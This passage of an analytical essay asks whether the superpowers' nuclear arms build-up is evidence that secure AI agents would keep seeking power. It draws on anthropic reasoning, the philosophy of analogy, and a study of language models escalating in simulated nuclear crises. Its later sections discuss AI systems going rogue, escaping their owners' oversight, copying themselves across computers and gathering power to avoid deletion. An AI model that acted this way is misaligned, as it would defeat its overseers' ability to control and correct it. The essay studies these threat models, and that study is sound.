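One objection is that people do the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years and mostly kept the docile ones. Customers also want agents that do as they are told, and an agent that spends its employer's money to gain influence for itself is a bad purchase. Hendrycks answers that competition will push people to supervise their systems less and less, until customers no longer notice what they are selecting for. Whether this happens depends on how easily customers can detect misbehaviour and how much it harms them, and biology can't settle either question.

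The history of states suggests another objection. States competed for survival for more than a century, and the more powerful ones were not clearly more likely to survive. Then a norm removed most of the danger. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the struggle between AI systems that he fears. If he is right about selection, though, an artificial agent would seek power because its predecessors spread that way. This explanation differs from instrumental convergence because an agent could inherit the habit even if more power no longer served its goals.

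### The nuclear states left out

Eight other states have built nuclear weapons. The warhead numbers below are widely used independent estimates for January 2025, and the judgements about security are rough.

| State | Warheads | Secure second strike? | Later course of the arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 225 | Yes, since about 1969 | Peaked near 500 in the 1970s, since more than halved |
| France | 290 | Yes, since the early 1970s | Peaked near 540 in the early 1990s, then fell by almost half |
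| China | 600 | Doubtful for decades, stronger now | About 250 in the early 2010s, since more than doubled |
| India | 180 | Partial | Growing slowly |
| Pakistan | 170 | Doubtful | Grew quickly, then levelled off |
| Israel | 90 | Probably, and no nuclear-armed neighbour | Little known growth |
| North Korea | 50 | Doubtful | Growing |
| South Africa | 0 | No | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |

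On these figures, the seven states that still have weapons held about 1,605 warheads in total. Kristensen and Korda's counts for January 2026 leave about 1,725 for the same seven, so their combined stockpile is probably still growing.

Britain and France are the most useful additions, because both have had a secure second strike for decades. Neither stopped expanding its arsenal as soon as it had one. France had fewer than a hundred warheads when its first missile submarine went on patrol, and more than five times as many twenty years later. But both countries levelled off at a small fraction of either superpower's arsenal and then made cuts, although Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise its ceiling to 260 warheads.

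China is harder to interpret. For decades it kept a small nuclear force that could threaten retaliation but not guarantee it. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, compared how nuclear rivals respond to mutual vulnerability, using archives for the superpowers and interviews with American and Chinese experts. The superpowers kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability, even though the technical basis for a lasting balance existed by the early to mid-1960s. Chinese policy and forces had long seemed consistent with accepting it. Yet Milne calculated that the United States might be able to limit the damage from a Chinese attack in some circumstances, so China wasn't fully secure when it showed this restraint.

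The recent Chinese build-up has the opposite problem. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports that in 2022 the Pentagon projected a Chinese stockpile of about 1,500 warheads by 2035, a higher estimate than it had made two years before. China could be a newly rich state trying to gain more power. It could also be trying to secure a second-strike capability that American sensors, accurate missiles and missile defences had put at risk. In that case, its build-up is no better a test of the hypothesis than the Soviet one was.

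India, Pakistan and North Korea are expanding their arsenals or have done so recently, but each has a dangerous enemy and an incomplete second-strike capability. Israel may have held back partly because it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a large build-up would be hard to hide. South Africa's white government gave up its whole arsenal around 1990, when Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola. It expected to lose power at home and may have wanted to keep the bombs from its successors. Its own survival was also far from assured, so its choice is weak evidence about how secure agents behave.

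### Restraint or lack of means?

The wider sample therefore adds only two fairly clear cases of secure states, Britain and France, and both stopped building. In the running example, a secure state that keeps building multiplies the odds by 4, and one that stops divides them by 4, because 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. If we generously count both superpowers as secure states that kept building, the four cases together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1, so someone who began at even odds stays there.

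This assumes that Britain and France could have built more, and the result depends largely on why they stopped. Suppose instead that each had a 75% chance of facing a limit, such as cost, that would have stopped it whatever it wanted. The probability of a build-up is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 if the hypothesis is true and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 if it is false. The probability of stopping is 0.8 if it is true and 0.95 if it is false, a ratio of about 0.84, which is hardly any evidence. The four cases together now give a ratio of about 11, and the same person moves to 92%.

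Poverty is a good explanation for the small arsenals of North Korea and of China under Mao, but not for China's in 2010, when it had the world's second-largest economy and only about 250 warheads. Nor does poverty fully explain Britain's small arsenal. Britain's economy is now larger, by most estimates, than the Soviet economy was in 1965, when the Soviet Union had over 6,000 warheads. Britain could afford more weapons if it spent less on other things. Its choice not to is evidence about how much it wants them, though the superpowers could buy the same number of warheads with a smaller share of their income.

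Protection by an ally explains more. Britain buys its submarine-launched missiles from the United States and is protected by the American arsenal, so it may want as much power as any other state and get it with less effort. France is a better test. It withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, partly because it doubted the American promise to defend it, and built an independent nuclear force that it still kept small by superpower standards. But France remained in the alliance, and an invader from the east would have had to get through West Germany and the American troops there first.

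Technical limits apply mostly to the newer nuclear states. A country can't build more warheads than its supply of plutonium and highly enriched uranium allows, and North Korea's output is small. A state that is building as fast as it can isn't showing restraint, even if it has few weapons.

A state that limits its warheads may also be gaining power in other ways. While China's nuclear force stayed small, the country was building up its industry and navy, and a sensible power-seeker would invest where it gained the most power. But one could say the same of almost any state that stopped adding warheads, so a defender of the hypothesis would need to specify in advance which kinds of power count.

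### States without the bomb

Studying all the nuclear states is better than studying two, but it is still a biased sample, much like going from Geddes's five fast-growing countries to East Asia. States that build nuclear weapons probably want power more than most, or fear their neighbours more. A full sample would also include states that never built the bomb, some of which, such as Canada and Sweden, had the skill to do so.

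Many of these states have been fairly safe from conquest since 1945, which makes them relevant to what agents do once they are secure. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that when fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory, some let their armies and institutions decay. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could do without a strong military and concentrated on taking the country's resources for himself. If the agent is the state, this case counts against the hypothesis, because Zaire was secure against conquest and grew weaker. Mobutu himself went on accumulating wealth, but he always had to fear a coup, and in 1997 rebels backed by neighbouring countries overthrew him.

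## Does it matter that the Cold War did not end in nuclear war?

Everyone who studies the Cold War lives in a world where it ended without a nuclear war. If the superpowers had fought one, few historians, perhaps none, would be left to study it. So even a study that covered every nuclear state and did not choose cases by their outcome would leave out the histories that ended in disaster. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can only observe what is compatible with their being alive.

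The effect could distort estimates of how dangerous the arsenals were and of how readily secure agents accumulate power. Most of the published argument is about the danger, but the accumulation hypothesis depends on the second kind of estimate.

### How close the superpowers came

If nuclear war had never been possible, no histories would be missing from our evidence. But in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American navy dropped depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. According to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*, two of the submarine's senior officers thought they were under full attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. A third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. McNamara later said that both sides had "lucked out" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in war*).

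Governments may have learned too little from such episodes. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas reviews research on how far anyone can predict or control a nuclear crisis, and argues that overconfidence in this ability is itself dangerous. We can conclude from this that peace was not guaranteed, but not how likely war was.

### The anthropic shadow

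Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from how often it has happened will underestimate that risk if the catastrophe tends to kill all observers. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it.

Of 100 such worlds, 50 have an eruption, and people survive in 5 of them. People also survive in the 50 worlds without an eruption. That makes 55 worlds with people in them, and only 5 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, one half, is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their past is:

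PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share falls towards zero as Q does, whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events nobody could survive, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that observers cannot find in their own past.

"Anthropic Shadow" is about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It lists nuclear war among the threats to humanity's existence, but holds that the distant past generally reveals little about dangers that people create. Others have since applied its idea to the Cold War. They argue that the absence of a nuclear war tells us almost nothing about how likely one was, because we would not be here to look back if one had happened.

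### Is survival itself evidence?

Thomas (2024) makes the main objection in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous world will usually find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true risk would suggest. But people are more likely to survive where catastrophes are rare, so their survival is evidence that the risk is low. He shows that these two effects cancel out, so survivors can estimate the risk from their record without correcting for their survival.

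In one of his examples, a man called Jacob flips a coin many times to learn how often it lands heads. His dog may bark whenever it sees heads, but happens never to do so. The silence would be evidence that there were few heads if Jacob hadn't already counted them. Since he has, it gives him no further evidence about the coin. In the volcano case, heads is an eruption and a bark is an eruption that kills everyone.

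The obvious reply is that Jacob would have been there to hear a bark, whereas nobody would have been there to record an eruption that killed everyone. To answer this, Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She can certainly treat the Earth's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts differs from her only in knowing that he is the Earthling, and Thomas sees no reason why this should change the Earthling's estimate of how rare they are.

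His argument assumes that people should match their confidence to the known chances, as they would for an ordinary coin toss, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. He had earlier developed a theory of when to do this in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), but he expects the assumption to remain controversial.

A forum post called *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives a more practical reason to count survival as evidence. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again with either gun. A player who keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time, while a player who switches survives both about once in 1,000. The player therefore has a reason to keep the gun, which would not be true if survival carried no information. One commenter replied that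 the calculation should include only what a survivor could have observed, but later withdrew the argument.

Estimates of how dangerous the Cold War was depend heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a 2023 forum post, assumes that the conflict had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that the two were equally likely at the outset. Humanity's chance of surviving was then either 1% or 90%. Counting survival as evidence gives odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, so the probability of the higher risk drops from 50% to about 1%. It stays at 50% if survival is left out.

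The post, also titled *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, reaches the 90 to 1 result under two rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random observer from their own world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give more weight to worlds with more observers. In the comments, a reader described conditions under which the anthropic shadow would still arise. There must be many inhabited planets, and people must reason as if they were a random sample only of those living after the invention of nuclear weapons. Both sides of the exchange thought this was an odd group to choose.

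Thomas's argument seems stronger, but survival is strong evidence only against very high risks. Survival is just 1.8 times as likely if the risk was 10% as if it was 50% (0.9 / 0.5). Some people do reach very high estimates when they consider the near-accidents. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes the podcast host Julia Galef, who would have given many of them about a 25% chance of leading to war. If ten independent near-accidents each carried that risk, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.75^10, or about 6%. Galef took this as a reason to doubt her estimates, and she was right to do so if survival counts as evidence.

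A nuclear war might also leave many people alive, which would weaken the filter. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a student's paper on nuclear close calls, assumes that a war would cut the world's population by 95%. If half of all worlds had such a war, about 5% of people would live in one of them:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.048

The filter is therefore strong even without extinction. If the war killed only a tenth of the population, the figure would be 47%, and there would be almost no filter.

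### Does war remove more of the accumulators?

Studying only rivals that avoided nuclear war distorts estimates of how readily secure agents accumulate power if rivals that keep building weapons are more or less likely to go to war than rivals that stop. If both are equally likely to go to war, the survivors are a fair sample in this respect.

The running example shows what happens when the survival rates differ. A war between the superpowers would end the history of both, so we can treat the pair as a single case that either accumulates or is satisfied. The probability that it accumulates is still 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Suppose, again for illustration, that accumulating rivals survive 60% of the time and satisfied rivals 90% of the time. The table shows the results for 100 worlds where the hypothesis is true and 100 where it is false.

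| | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals accumulate | 80 | 20 |
| Accumulating rivals that survive | 48 | 12 |
| Rivals are satisfied | 20 | 80 |
| Satisfied rivals that survive | 18 | 72 |
| All surviving worlds | 66 | 84 |

One approach is to condition on survival, which means looking only at the surviving worlds. If the hypothesis is true, 48 of the 66 surviving worlds contain accumulating rivals, a probability of 0.727. If it is false, 12 of the 84 surviving worlds do, a probability of 0.143. The likelihood ratio is about 5.1, so someone who began at even odds would now give the hypothesis a probability of 84%.

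The other approach counts survival as part of the evidence. The rivals accumulate and survive in 48 of 100 worlds if the hypothesis is true and in 12 of 100 if it is false. The ratio is 0.48 / 0.12 = 4, the same as without considering war, so the same person moves to 80%. The 60% survival rate cancels because it applies to accumulating rivals whether or not the hypothesis is true.

The two answers differ because conditioning leaves out the bottom row of the table. Survival is a little less likely if the hypothesis is true (0.66, against 0.84 if it is false), because more rivals then accumulate and accumulation is dangerous. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.79, and multiplying 5.1 by it gives about 4.

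Now reverse the survival rates, so that accumulating rivals survive 90% of the time and satisfied rivals 60%.

- If the hypothesis is true, 72 worlds with accumulating rivals survive and 12 with satisfied rivals do. The probability of accumulation among survivors is 72 / 84 = 0.857.
- If it is false, the numbers are 18 and 48, and the probability is 18 / 66 = 0.273.

Conditioning on survival now gives a ratio of about 3.1, which moves the same person to 76%. Counting survival as evidence still gives a ratio of 0.72 / 0.18 = 4.

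If arsenals make war more likely, conditioning on the absence of nuclear war makes the superpowers' build-up stronger evidence for the hypothesis. War would have removed many of the states that built up arsenals, so finding one among the survivors is more informative. The build-up is weaker evidence if arsenals prevent war, because states that built them up are then overrepresented among the survivors.

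### Why the dispute matters less for accumulation

With these assumed figures, the choice of method changes the final probability by only about four percentage points in either direction. In the forum post's example about the risk of war, that choice made the difference between 1% and 50%.

In that example, survival was the only evidence about risk, so anyone who set it aside had no evidence left. But the main evidence about accumulation is what the two states built, and people in a surviving world could have found that their superpowers had stopped at a few hundred warheads. We can therefore use most of the evidence from the arsenals with either method.

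Counting survival leaves the ratio at 4, for the same reason that Jacob learned nothing from the dog's silence. If survival depends only on what the states built, then once we know what they built, their survival is no further evidence about the hypothesis. That condition may not hold, because states that want power for many purposes might also take greater risks in a crisis. Suppose accumulating rivals survive 50% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false. The ratio then falls to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.6), or about 3.3, so survival is slight evidence against the hypothesis.

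The dispute would also matter more if arsenals had a much larger effect on the chance of war. If accumulating rivals survived 90% of the time and satisfied rivals only 10%, conditioning on survival would cut the ratio to about 1.4. This is because nearly all surviving worlds would contain accumulating rivals if the hypothesis were true, and most would even if it were false.

It is unclear whether large arsenals make war more or less likely. More weapons mean more opportunities for accidents and false alarms, but a small arsenal can tempt an enemy to destroy it once a war has begun. We can't settle this by looking at the Cold War, because there was no pair of satisfied superpowers to compare. The 60% and 90% could be badly wrong, or even reversed. This uncertainty is a better reason for caution than the philosophical dispute.

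### What the archives leave out

A different filter affects the written record, because historians can read only what somebody kept and later made available. The available records of the two superpowers differ greatly. Green could use the declassified papers of three American administrations, whereas Podvig's Soviet evidence came partly from Kataev's papers, which are limited to what he saw and chose to keep.

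The gaps in the records matter more for explaining the arsenals than for estimating their size. Historians have the US Strategic Air Command's 1956 target study but nothing as complete from the Soviet side. Target lists and service rivalry look like American causes, perhaps partly because the American files are open.

Secrecy may also make both states look more defensive than they were, because governments have good reason to keep quiet about methods that still give them an advantage, such as ways of tracking submarines. Suppose a government's files contain 100 papers about deterring an attack and 100 about gaining an advantage, and it releases 60 of the first kind and 20 of the second. Three-quarters of the papers historians read will be about deterrence, instead of half. Evidence that a secure state wanted more than security would be the most likely to be missing. There may be some bias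 in the other direction too, since a plan for massive destruction attracts more attention than a routine maintenance memo.

Some of the missing papers probably still exist, unlike the histories that a war would have erased. Their release could change our understanding of the Cold War, as the Soviet figures for missile accuracy did.

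## Are artificial agents enough like states for the case to carry over?

Even complete archives would be evidence only about the United States and the Soviet Union. The inference also depends on its fourth step, that artificial agents share whatever made those two states accumulate power, and more Cold War history can't establish that. This step applies a conclusion about one kind of thing to a very different kind, and philosophers of science have tried to say when such arguments work.

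### What makes an analogy a good argument

An analogy can suggest a question or help to justify an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that analogies have done the first with considerable success and describes the second as a related role. The comparison with the superpowers has suggested the question of what artificial agents would do once they were safe, but it is much less clear whether it helps to answer that question.

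*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* explains the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations hold between the two domains. For example, states have rivals, and artificial agents may have them too. Vertical relations hold within one domain, as when having a rival leads a state to arm. The argument uses the horizontal relations to infer that a vertical relation found among states also holds for artificial agents, so that an agent with a rival can be expected to gather power.

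Paul Bartha, another philosopher, objected that Hesse's account relies too heavily on horizontal relations. His "articulation model" focuses on the vertical ones, specifically on what kind of link connects the shared features to the predicted one. On this view, a long list of resemblances gives an argument little support by itself. States and data centres both use a great deal of electricity, for example, but electricity use is not why the superpowers built missiles. A single difference can also defeat the argument if it means that the link does not hold in the new case.

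The superpower case is hard to judge by Bartha's test for analogies because scholars disagree, even for states, about the vertical link, which here means what caused them to seek power. Fear and rivalry between armed services are both possible causes, but neither would carry over to a secure agent with one set of goals. The only cause that clearly would carry over is the general usefulness of power.

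### Steel's circle

Toxicologists have a similar problem, since they test chemicals on animals to learn what the chemicals would do to people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel argued that they can extrapolate through a shared mechanism. If a chemical causes cancer in rats by a known series of steps, and people's bodies go through the same steps, it probably causes cancer in people.

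Steel saw that this reasoning risks being circular. To know that people share the mechanism, researchers must already know a good deal about how the chemical works in people, and if they knew enough about that, they would not need the evidence from rats.

His solution is to compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that grows on mouldy grain and nuts, causes liver cancer in rats but does little to mice. By comparing how the livers of rats, mice and people process it, researchers could judge, without giving anyone the poison, that rats were the better guide to its effects on people.

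For the accumulation hypothesis, the steps might be that an agent has a goal, sees that more power would serve that goal, judges the power to be worth the sacrifices needed to get it, and acquires it. Artificial agents are most likely to differ from states at the third step, because they may have different goals and face different sacrifices. But someone who knew an artificial agent's goals, and how it weighed power against other things, could predict its behaviour without referring to the Cold War. Steel's method also starts from a mechanism that researchers have already established in the animal, but nobody has established which mechanism produced the superpowers' arsenals.

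### Can one system stand in for another?

A bolder approach comes from physics. Nobody can get near a black hole to check whether it gives off Hawking radiation, the faint glow that theory predicts. But physicists can make a "dumb hole", a fluid that flows so fast in one region that sound can't escape it, much as light can't escape a black hole. Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2015 that finding the equivalent radiation in a dumb hole could help confirm that black holes radiate.

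*What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) sets out their reasoning. The models of the two systems have the same mathematical structure, and the predicted effect should not depend on what the system is made of. Observing the effect in a dumb hole would then support its existence in black holes much more strongly than an ordinary analogy could. But this works only insofar as there is independent evidence that the effect does not depend on the material. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) replies that the argument begs the question, because a dumb hole can tell us about black holes only if we already accept that black holes follow the shared model.

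Structural realists treat a state as a black box. If anarchy makes any agent seek power, whatever is inside it, the superpowers could stand in for artificial agents. Independent evidence that anarchy has this effect would have to come from agents that differed from the superpowers but behaved the same way in the same situation. The smaller nuclear states don't provide it, since Britain and France were secure and their arsenals levelled off at a few hundred warheads.

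Realism also lacks equations that anyone has confirmed for both states and machines. Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, has at least proposed some that apply to agents in general. Each agent's satisfaction depends on its own power, s, and on everyone's power together:

u = s^α / (sum of the squares of all agents' power), with α greater than 2

Poulshock sets α at 2.25. For an agent with power s and no rivals left, the formula reduces to s^2.25 / s², or s^0.25, so doubling its power still makes it about 19% better off. Such an agent would keep accumulating power even once it was secure. But this follows from two of Poulshock's starting assumptions, that agents want more power in absolute terms and want others to be weak. He aimed to reproduce how realists already think states behave. The equations therefore show that one can state realism without mentioning states,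 but not whether artificial agents would want power in the first place.

### What has to be true before an agent seeks power

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith divides the mechanism into smaller parts. He gives three sets of prerequisites for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

- Agency: the AI can make plans, its plans actually drive what it does, it sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
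- Motivation: it cares about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, however useful they would be.
- Incentive: going rogue is its best option overall, given everything else it cares about.

Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk, including himself in earlier work, have been too vague about incentives. The usefulness of power gives an agent some reason to seek it, but the agent may have stronger reasons not to. He compares such an agent to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, dislikes lying and stealing, wants to avoid getting caught, and likes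 her job.

Some assumed figures show how these combine. Suppose an agent values its best obedient option at 50 and the power it could seize at 100, minus 10 for what it must do to get it. Failure is worth 0. If its chance of success is p, going rogue is worth 90p, so it should try only if p is above 50/90, or about 56%. If the obedient option were worth 80, p would have to exceed about 89%. If the obedient option stayed at 50 but failure were worth -50, p would have to exceed about 71%. The required chance of success differs across the three cases, although power is equally useful to the agent in each.

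Deciding whether seeking power was worthwhile was much easier for a superpower than it is for an artificial agent. A government that ordered more missiles nearly always got them, broke no law that anyone could enforce, and had no superior to punish it. The main drawbacks were the expense and the rival's reaction. We can therefore learn little from this history about how an agent behaves when seeking power means defying someone who can stop it.

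Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. Companies want systems that can run a business or carry out a scientific experiment, and such work requires planning towards outcomes. He is much less sure about incentives. The usual argument assumes an AI so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such an AI would have little to fear from failure and could choose a route it didn't mind taking. An AI without that advantage would have to weigh everything the employee does.

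As with Bostrom's argument, the example of the superpowers is relevant to the less certain case, in which rivals are roughly equal. It would be a useful guide to that case if the superpowers' incentives resembled an AI's.

### The features that matter

| Feature | The superpowers | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range aims | Yes, though leaders changed every few years | Depends on the task, from minutes to years |
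| Unity | Divided among services, ministries and politicians | Possibly greater, but copies and parts may conflict |
| Higher authority | None | Owners, developers and courts, unless an agent escapes them |
| Vulnerability | Each could be ruined but hardly conquered | Operators can usually switch them off |
| Rivals of equal strength | One | Perhaps many, perhaps none |
| Source of goals | History, ideology and politics | Training, which developers control only in part |

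Artificial agents differ from states most in having an authority above them that protects and supervises them. Hendrycks listed ways an AI system might lose that protection and supervision, such as involvement in crime or war. These are possible, but in such cases the agent's circumstances have already changed a great deal.

An AI system that its operator can delete is not secure. If it gathers power to avoid deletion, it is acting more like the Soviet Union of the 1960s, before its missiles were safe from a first strike. A system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers might survive almost any attack, but it would still lack a secure second strike if it had no way to retaliate.

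Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies theories of war between states to a conflict between AI systems and people, but only for AI with roughly human levels of power. A strategic theory does not apply to a person who steps on an anthill, because the person loses almost nothing by it. The superpower case likewise applies only to AI about as powerful as the people it faces.

Goldstein also points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. He worries that the two sides would then struggle to agree on limits to a war, such as sparing each other's cities. The lack of such targets would also weaken Cold War-style deterrence, which worked by threatening cities that both governments wanted to keep. The balance of power could also change faster than it did between the superpowers, since AI capabilities may improve in sudden jumps. A side that expects to fall behind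 has a reason to act early, even if it is safe now.

AI systems might not act as a single side. Goldstein describes how they could learn to, starting with small joint actions such as strikes and moving on to pooled money, police forces and taxes. He adds that they could fight a civil war without a government of their own. If they did develop these institutions, they would be more like states, but partly because they would also have acquired a state's internal divisions.

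Training has no close equivalent among states. Developers can try to give an AI modest goals or a strong dislike of seizing power before they deploy it, but nobody could shape the Soviet Union's goals in advance. If developers succeed, the usefulness of power may never outweigh those goals or that dislike. They may also fail without noticing. Carlsmith mentions an AI that learns to avoid harm and interprets this as preventing harm in the distant future, which could give it a very long-term goal that its developers never chose.

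### The best case on each side

The strongest argument for applying the superpower case to artificial agents is that the superpowers pursued their goals inconsistently. Their leaders changed, their armed services quarrelled, and their voters or party officials had other priorities. If even they found power useful enough to keep accumulating it after they were safe, an agent with one goal and a good memory should see its usefulness more clearly and pursue power more steadily. Developers are trying to build such agents, and competition might favour the ones that gather power.

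This argument works only if the superpowers built up their arsenals in spite of their internal divisions. If they did so because of those divisions, for instance through rivalry between military services, a more unified agent would accumulate less power. The reason the arsenals grew therefore affects both how strong the evidence is and whether unity makes an artificial agent more or less likely than a state to accumulate power.

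The case may not carry over to artificial agents because the leading explanations of the superpowers' arsenals rely on an equal enemy and a divided government. An artificial agent may have neither, and it will probably have an overseer and trained goals, which the superpowers lacked. Developers can also build agents with short or long time horizons and with few or many powers, so what artificial agents usually do depends partly on which ones people decide to build.

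For agents under working supervision, the arguments against applying the Cold War case are clearly stronger than the arguments for it. The comparison is better for agents that have escaped control and face rivals of similar strength. But those agents would have good reason to be afraid, so their accumulation of power would test the hypothesis no better than most of the Cold War did.

### Lessons for governments

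Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are so common that the superpower case can look better established than it is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. These works cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules within a country.

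In these works, AI usually takes the place of the nuclear weapon or nuclear power station, and states remain states. Under one proposal, adapted from mutual assured destruction, governments would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through superintelligent AI. Other works discuss whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or whether governments could control advanced chips as they control uranium. The argument from superpowers to artificial agents instead puts the AI in the place of the state.

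Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from plans that failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem less outlandish. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one work in the review attributes this to the perception that the plan would lock in American dominance. Even if chips don't resemble uranium, a government can learn from this that rivals will resist an AI treaty that freezes one country's lead. The differences can also be instructive, as when an inspection method that worked for uranium turns out to be useless for software.

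Predictions about how agents will behave don't allow that freedom. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and most of the uses Hatz defends are closer to conceptual. Some of the reviewed works warn that, even for policy, nuclear history is only a single case, with no record of how events would have gone under different conditions. The 43 works therefore show that nuclear history can help people think about AI policy, but they give almost no support to the claim that a secure artificial agent would keep accumulating power.

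### Language models in a nuclear crisis

One way around Steel's circle is to study artificial agents directly. Language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can now play the leaders of rival nuclear states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament between three of them: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

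The two imaginary states loosely resemble the superpowers of about 1958 to 1962. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and better technology, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a fear that the enemy was about to strike first. Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

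On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden score from −95 to 1,000, with limited nuclear use at 450. At nuclear levels, an action had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

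At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95% of the games, and the level of threats against major cities or higher in 76%. The first figure may slightly overstate actual use, because the scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike. Payne counted 268 nuclear moves with a visible response, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them.

| Model | Reached limited nuclear use or higher | Threatened cities or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
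|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents raised GPT-5.2's already extreme moves to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up about 7% of choices.

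Deadlines changed GPT-5.2 the most. Without a deadline, it usually held back and lost every game against the other models. The median of its highest moves was 175, the level of moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes just before time ran out. It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident turned them into all-out war.

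Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. Two of the four deadline scenarios also told the players that they faced destruction or the overthrow of their government. A model that becomes aggressive when told it will otherwise be destroyed is responding to insecurity, which is the rival explanation for the superpowers' arsenals.

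### What the game rewarded

The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap, so a model that conceded would normally lose ground. A large enough lead won the game. The briefings also warned that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. Heavy escalation therefore shows that the models could find and use the means the game rewarded. This is relevant to Carlsmith's agency prerequisites, but people had already set the models' goals and decided what would serve those goals.

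The game is also a poor test of accumulation. Arsenals could shrink through fighting but never grow, so no model had to decide whether it had enough warheads. The models could seek territory, but only in a crisis that threatened their state or its position in the world, so the game did not test whether they would seek it when they knew their state was safe.

GPT-5.2's losing games are more informative about training. It often held back even when it recognised that restraint was making it lose. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings of its answers may have taught it to avoid escalation as an end in itself, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, trained goals can outweigh the usefulness of power, at least until the pressure becomes severe.

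The differences between models also count against treating an agent as a black box. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, and their game ended within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, with the same forces and the same briefing, played for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Each pairing played this scenario only once or so, which is too few games to be sure of the pattern. But structural realism needs behavior to be robust to differences between agents, and that robustness would have made the two games more alike.

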